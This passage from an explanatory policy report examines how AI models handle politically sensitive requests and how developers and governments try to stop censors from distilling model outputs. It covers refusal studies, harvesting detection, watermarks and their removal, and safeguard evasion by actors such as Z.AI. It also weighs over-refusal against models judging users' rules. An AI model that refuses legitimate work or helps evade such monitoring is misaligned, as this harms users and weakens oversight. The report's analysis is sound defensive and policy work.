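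That effect is limited because newer models have replaced those in the study and a protester can write her own flyer. It matters more when a company builds a product on one cautious model, because users may never learn why the product avoids some subjects.

### Trying to separate safety from politics

A refusal doesn't show whether a model is avoiding harm or avoiding politics. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by removing the potentially harmful parts of a prompt and checking whether the model still refused.

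The researchers assembled 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half came from tweets that X had removed under its own rules or at a government's request. The rest came from a list of questions that are sensitive in China, adapted to other countries. A DeepSeek model rewrote the material to make the sensitive point blunt and explicit. GPT-4o then extracted the topic of each prompt, and the researchers asked seven models whether they could answer questions about that topic. They counted any refusal of this much milder question as censorship.

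Most refusals disappeared when the models were given the topic questions instead of the blunt prompts. GPT-4o's refusal rate fell from 37% to 7%, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 32% to 1%. A Llama model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 went from 26% to 12%, the highest rate on the topic questions among the models that gave usable answers. Llama 3.1 8B appears to refuse far more often, at 27%, but that rate excludes the 87% of its answers to the topic questions that Yadav and colleagues left out because they were irrelevant or nonsensical. Refusals made up about 3% of all its answers to those questions.

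They conclude that most of the models practise some censorship, but their measure doesn't support this very well because it counted "I don't know" as a complete refusal. A model that gave this answer because it had no information about a local scandal would be counted as censoring it. The result for the distilled Llama is also hard to attribute to Chinese state censorship, since *R1dacted* found that DeepSeek's distilled models censored almost none of the questions that R1 did.

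The large drop in refusals is also ambiguous. The models could have been reacting to hostile wording and apparent intent, as safety training teaches them to, or they could have refused legitimate political questions because of how those questions were phrased. Yadav and colleagues use both readings. Their introduction describes a fall in refusals as a sign of political censorship, but they later count only the refusals that remain.

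In another experiment, the researchers erased information about politics from a model's internal representation of each prompt while trying to leave the rest intact. Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of the blunt prompts fell from 63% to 15%, which suggests that the model was reacting to the political subject itself. But Llama Guard 3, a safety filter, stopped giving valid answers after the same procedure, so the erasure can damage more than a model's ability to recognize politics.

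The Oversight Board's comparison is more convincing because only the target of the request changes, so blunt wording can't explain the gap. It also fits Yadav and colleagues' finding that models complied most often with prompts about the United States and France and least often with those about China and Russia. Neither study tested labelling or rewriting, so neither shows how models would treat the four people asking about Mill Lane.

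### Refuse, judge the rule, or comply

A developer could train its model to refuse all political labelling. Petrie's contractor could then go elsewhere, much as the campaign against Japan's prime minister seems to have gone ahead after ChatGPT refused to plan it. The refusals would mainly harm other users. A moderator couldn't get help finding threats against officials, because those are political too. The writer at risk wouldn't learn which sentence could get her arrested. Researchers would lose a tool that both the Oversight Board and Yadav and colleagues relied on.

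A model can use the information it has better by judging the rule it is asked to apply. It could label threats for anyone, but decline to find posts that harm the image of officials when the request suggests a government client. This would hinder moderators very little. It would hinder researchers and writers at risk more, because they sometimes have to quote the censor's rule. A contractor could also avoid the refusal by describing the same posts in neutral words. The model could still help some of these researchers and writers by working on a single draft that the user claims as her own, or by discussing why a censor would object to a few sample posts.

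There is also an objection of principle. OpenAI argues that if its models chose which instructions to follow based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Using Article 19(3) as the standard partly meets this objection, because governments, not OpenAI, negotiated it. But a model that applied it to every country's speech laws would make many disputed decisions that nobody could appeal.

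The remaining choice is to comply and rely on other defences, such as checking who customers are and looking for patterns across accounts. All four people then get their labels at once. If those defences fail, the harm falls on the residents of Mill Lane, who never used the model and may not find out why their posts vanished. Monitoring also has a downside for the writer at risk, because a company's investigators may read the draft. And if the contractor runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer has no accounts to check.

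The most sensible policy for a company-hosted model is probably to comply with ordinary labelling requests and refuse only when the request itself gives strong evidence of censorship, such as a stated government client combined with a rule against criticism, or a demand for the authors' locations. This would stop only careless censors, but a broader refusal would stop few of the careful ones, because they can use other models, and it would turn away many more moderators, researchers and frightened writers.

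As a further precaution, a model that removes a claim from somebody's text can add a line listing what it left out. The writer at risk and the moderator lose nothing, and the researcher gains a record. The contractor can delete the line, but anyone collecting thousands of rewrites to train another model would have to delete it from every one.

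## What can developers and governments do outside the model?

If a developer lets its model label posts for almost anyone who asks, catching Deputy Mayor Petrie's contractor requires people and software that can see more than one conversation. The large AI companies already monitor across conversations to stop rivals from training on their models' outputs. But they designed this monitoring for campaigns of millions of exchanges about coding and reasoning, and a censor's collection of labelled posts could be far smaller.

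### Spotting bulk collection

A single request to label a post looks harmless. Anthropic gives the similar example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic's classifiers therefore detect patterns across requests, such as huge volume in a few narrow areas and highly repetitive wording. Some detect attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning. When Anthropic is confident that requests belong to a harvesting campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts.

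The NSA, CISA and FBI recommended similar checks in their September 2026 advisory. According to AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns*, the warning signs include heavy use relative to the price of a subscription and new accounts that go straight to maximum usage.

These defences seem to have some effect on large campaigns. The Chinese company Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, partly because of increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The collectors are adapting too. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that the ways of using American models' outputs were becoming more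 sophisticated.

A censor may need only a small number of requests to train a filter. At its peak, Alibaba's harvesting of Claude reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. At 25 posts per request, the batch size in the case of the Iranian and Gulf users, the 16,000 or so examples behind Chu and colleagues' Taiwanese filter would take about 640 requests. One of Alibaba's accounts sent more than that in a day, and a busy forum might send as many. No volume detector would flag the 30 answers used to train a model to censor Taiwan.

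The content of a rule is a better clue to censorship than its repetition, because a moderator's software also sends the same rule with every post. A developer could search its traffic for rules against criticising officials and have an investigator look at the accounts that use them. That would probably find some monitoring offices, along with researchers and frightened writers who had quoted the same rules.

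### Linking accounts and checking identities

Banning accounts one at a time achieves little when replacements are ready. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so companies there often reach it through proxy services that resell access. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly shifted its traffic to another pool. Anthropic now tries to trace related accounts to the organisation behind them so it can act against them all together. Shared payment details or timing can reveal the connection, as with DeepSeek's accounts.

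Linking accounts works best against an organisation that has many of them. It does nothing against a contractor with only one account, and little against a company that buys its data. According to Anthropic, the vendors who sold Claude transcripts to SenseTime had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' services, so the accounts belonged to people who may never have heard of SenseTime.

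Identity checks make it harder to replace a banned account. Anthropic can require them when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran, and it bans accounts that fail. It has also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which it says people exploited most often to set up fraudulent accounts.

A check like this would stop someone using an invented name, but Petrie's contractor may be a registered company with a real director and a working credit card. The developer would learn who was paying for the account but not who the contractor's client was. The writer at risk might reasonably refuse to link her passport to a draft that could get her arrested. If she lives in an unsupported country, her location alone could trigger the check.

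Companies can also share technical details of a campaign, such as the network addresses it uses. Anthropic shares these with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and information from such partners helped it identify some of the companies it accused in February. Without sharing, a customer hindered by one company's safeguards can switch to another company's model. Z.AI (also called Zhipu) stopped trying to extract cyber skills from Anthropic's Fable model after safeguards degraded the results. Its employees switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

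MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that U.S. agencies want model providers, cloud platforms and resellers of model access to share more intelligence. But SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that competing AI companies have no established way to do this. The agencies' advisory doesn't name anyone to bring the companies together or specify what legal protection they would need. A shared list would also work only among the companies that use it.

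### Why hiding the reasoning helps so little

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. For a hard problem, this reasoning is often the most valuable part for a student model, because the final answer alone teaches it little about how to solve the next problem. Anthropic therefore encrypts Claude's reasoning and shows users a summary. It has also stopped new developer accounts from altering the earlier parts of a conversation on which the reasoning depends.

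Even if Anthropic hides Claude's reasoning and shows only its answers, a contractor can still collect training examples. Suppose Claude labels the Mill Lane post "sensitive" because it accuses a named official of diverting water to a relative's business. The post and its label together make a complete training example. If Claude softens the post instead, the original and the softened version also make one.

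The reasoning would probably add little for simple labels, since CoPE and BERT both learned from labels without explanations. It might help more with evasive answers, where it could show which fact the model left out and why. But a customer can ask for a short explanation with each answer, and moderators often need one to tell a user why a post was removed.

### Marking outputs

A developer can hide a statistical mark in a model's text and later look for traces of it in other models. In the method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues described in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), a secret key divides the vocabulary into two groups before each word, and the model leans towards one of them. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words. If the groups are equal in size and a text of *n* words contains *g* favoured ones, the score is

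$$z = \frac{g - n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}$$

This score measures how far the count of favoured words is above the number expected by chance. A 200-word text with 130 favoured words scores about 4.2. Unmarked text would score that high less than once in 50,000 tries.

A student model, which is trained on another model's output, can inherit that model's watermark. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander and colleagues trained models on watermarked text. With access to the student's parameters, they could detect the watermark even when only 5% of the training text carried it, with less than a one in 100,000 chance of such a result arising by coincidence. But in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), Leyi Pan and colleagues found that a determined copier could remove an inherited watermark while keeping most of what the student had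 learned.

Watermarking a chatbot's replies doesn't seem to make them much worse for ordinary users. Google DeepMind tested its method, SynthID-Text, on nearly 20 million replies from its Gemini chatbot and reported in 2024 that users' ratings showed no loss of quality.

The mark is hard to detect in short texts. The softened version of the Mill Lane post has 21 words. If 14 of them came from the favoured group, about the same proportion as in the longer example, that would be weak evidence of a mark, because unmarked text would have at least that many about one time in eleven. The mark could still be clear across thousands of such rewrites taken together. A one-word label can't be marked this way, because the model would have to choose between "sensitive" and "not sensitive" according to the key instead of the post.

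Another method marks a set of labels by getting a few wrong on purpose. Szyller and colleagues tested it on image classifiers in *DAWN* (2021), changing the answers to fewer than 0.5% of queries. A copy trained on those answers learned the deliberate mistakes, and the owner could identify the copy by querying it with the same items. In a collection of 16,000 labels, this would mean fewer than 80 false ones. A censor might never notice them, but a moderator given labels with the same kind of errors could delete a harmless post or leave a threat online.

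All these marks help a developer prove what happened only once the training is over, and only if the developer can examine or query the student model. DeepSeek publishes its models, so an investigator could look for a mark in them, but not in a filter that runs on a propaganda office's own server.

### Making outputs less useful

Developers can also try to make their models' outputs less useful for training other models. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani et al., 2025) proposes a method that works as the model writes its reasoning. It estimates how much each possible next word would worsen a student model trained on the text, then shifts the choice towards words that would worsen it more. Since many words would serve the reader about equally well, the answer can stay useful while the student learns less. A stronger shift harms the student more but also makes the original model's answers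 less accurate.

The method works only when an output can be worded in different ways. Reasoning that runs to hundreds of words leaves plenty of room for this and a rewritten paragraph leaves some, but a yes-or-no label leaves none, so the only way to spoil it is to make it wrong.

The three US agencies suggest changing the responses sent to suspected distillers. According to SecureWorld, a developer could make the reasoning shallower, reach the same answer by a different route or vary the style, without telling the account holder. Varying the style might help a censor, since a student model trained on ten different ways of leaving Petrie out of a story could learn the omission better than a model trained on one. Shallower reasoning could produce worse labels, but a censor who deletes every flagged post can tolerate many mistakes.

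Degrading the answers given to suspected harvesters could harm many innocent customers. If harvesters are as rare among accounts as the censor's targets were among the 10 million posts, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would again be wrong about more than nine in ten of the accounts it flagged, so ordinary customers would receive most of the degraded answers. The agencies want AI safety researchers and outside evaluators to be told about such changes, but the volunteer who moderates Mill Lane's message board would get worse labels without being told why.

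### Open-weight classifiers and their licences

None of these defences covers an open-weight classifier that runs on the censor's own computer. The developer can only decide what to release and on what terms.

Chakrabarti and colleagues propose a variation of OpenRAIL, a family of licences that allow broad use of a model but prohibit particular uses. Their version would protect users' privacy and prohibit mass surveillance, with definitions based on guidance from a United Nations special rapporteur. Anyone who passed the model on would have to keep the restrictions, and the licensor could restrict the model if it detected a violation.

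The proposed ban on mass surveillance has a gap, because censorship doesn't always involve surveillance. A program that deletes complaints about Petrie without recording who wrote them might comply with the ban. A clause against helping a government find lawful speech to suppress would fit the problem better, though lawyers would have to argue about which speech was lawful and under whose law.

Enforcement is harder still. CoPE returns only a 0 or a 1, and a deleted post carries no sign of which classifier flagged it. Investigators could submit test posts to a platform, as King, Pan and Roberts did, and compare the removals with CoPE's characteristic mistakes. But they would have to guess the censor's written policy and work out which removals came from the classifier rather than from keyword lists or human reviewers. Even if they succeeded, CoPE's owner would need a court willing to rule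 against a company that was following its government's orders. Chakrabarti and colleagues expect the restrictions to create more accountability only "in places where rule of law is respected".

A censor worried about the terms could also choose another model. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not ban surveillance or censorship.

The restrictions would mostly deter companies that could be hurt by breaking them. A European moderation firm that wanted to sell its services to Petrie's office would probably have a lawyer read the licence first, and a cloud company could cite the licence when closing a customer's account. The benefit is modest, but a well-drafted clause would barely burden ordinary moderators.

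### What the US government has done

In April 2026 the White House's science office issued NSTM-4, a memorandum on foreign distillation of American models. Michael Kratsios, who runs the office, said the government would share intelligence about the distillation campaigns with American AI companies and help them develop defences, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The joint advisory in September gave companies more detail and recommendations, but doesn't require them to act.

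Congress has been considering sanctions. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act by 43 votes to 0 in April. According to a summary by FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill, the government would assess foreign attacks on closed American models and publish a list of the attackers. It could then sanction the attackers or add them to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology.

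The bill had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging its passage. As of October, the government had also not used its existing power to put Chinese open-weight model companies on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). That month, members of both parties proposed another bill that would have NIST, the US standards agency, develop guidance on countering foreign distillation and would bring companies together to discuss cyber defence (*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, CyberScoop, 2026).

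The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, supports the sanctions bill in principle but thinks the bill defines model extraction too broadly because it relies heavily on violations of a company's terms of service. Those terms can prohibit a lot of harmless behaviour. A foreign researcher who collected Claude's labels to train a model for studying its biases might break them just as Petrie's contractor would.

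The bill is also too narrow as a measure against censorship. It covers only closed models, so a censor could train on the outputs of an open-weight model without risking sanctions under it. And it targets copying regardless of what the copied skill is for, so a company that copied Claude's coding ability could face the same penalties as one that copied its evasive answers.

### Whether export rules reach censorship tools

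Export rules can depend on what a product will do abroad, but they are poorly suited to this problem. American rules restrict technical information with military uses, and some information with both civilian and military uses. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that leading models can probably generate such information, but that the responsible agencies have given no authoritative guidance on model outputs. Even with guidance, a list of posts marked "sensitive" would be very different from the technical information these rules restrict, such as a missile design.

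It is unsettled whether letting a foreigner use a model counts as an export. An essay in the Harvard Law Review about controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models argues that neither the regulation nor the law behind it establishes that it does.

Export rules on surveillance technology may cover some of these tools. The European Union's 2021 regulation on dual-use exports covers tools specially designed for the covert surveillance of people. Authorities can also require a licence for a surveillance tool that isn't on the EU's control list if it may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. A platform that profiles Iranians by political leaning could well be covered. A classifier that reads public posts and returns a 0 or a 1 probably wouldn't be, and a file of labelled posts is even less likely to be. American export rules generally exempt software that anyone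 can obtain freely, which would include many open-weight classifiers.

Governments have had more success by naming companies. In February 2024 the US Commerce Department put Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network equipment, on the Entity List because Egypt had used its products for web monitoring and censorship. The department removed Sandvine in October, after the company began leaving markets like Egypt. Sandvine had reason to cooperate because it depended on American technology and customers.

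A company that needs only text is harder to restrict. The Commerce Department put SenseTime on the Entity List in 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang, yet Anthropic says SenseTime later obtained conversations with Claude. Dagher (2026) writes in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that American data companies also sell specialised training data to Chinese AI laboratories. Dagher criticises policymakers for ignoring this trade when existing law could stop it.

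Limits on computing power would not help much either. The US rule that took effect in November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power in overseas data centres, but CoPE runs on a single graphics card.

### Who benefits from action against distillation

One objection is that these measures mainly protect the business of a few American companies. CyberScoop points out that artists, authors and media organisations are suing such companies over the material they used for training. Caixin Global reports that OpenAI and Anthropic championed the government's investigation, while Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face signed a letter in July 2026 asking policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unauthorised copying. Even if all the measures worked perfectly, Baidu would still sell its filters, anyone could still download Qwen3Guard, and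 China would still employ human reviewers.

Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* replies that the US government has its own interest in keeping advanced capabilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems. This is a fair answer to the charge of commercial favouritism, but not to the point about censorship, because deleting complaints about a water main doesn't require advanced capabilities.

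Investigators looking for distillation sometimes find other abuses, which is how Anthropic learned about the Chinese police bureau's case management system. Linking accounts and checking identities can also expose a monitoring office that uses Claude directly, and most documented cases involve direct use. Encrypted reasoning and sanctions for copying do much less for people whose posts are removed, who may get more help from an archive such as China Digital Times.
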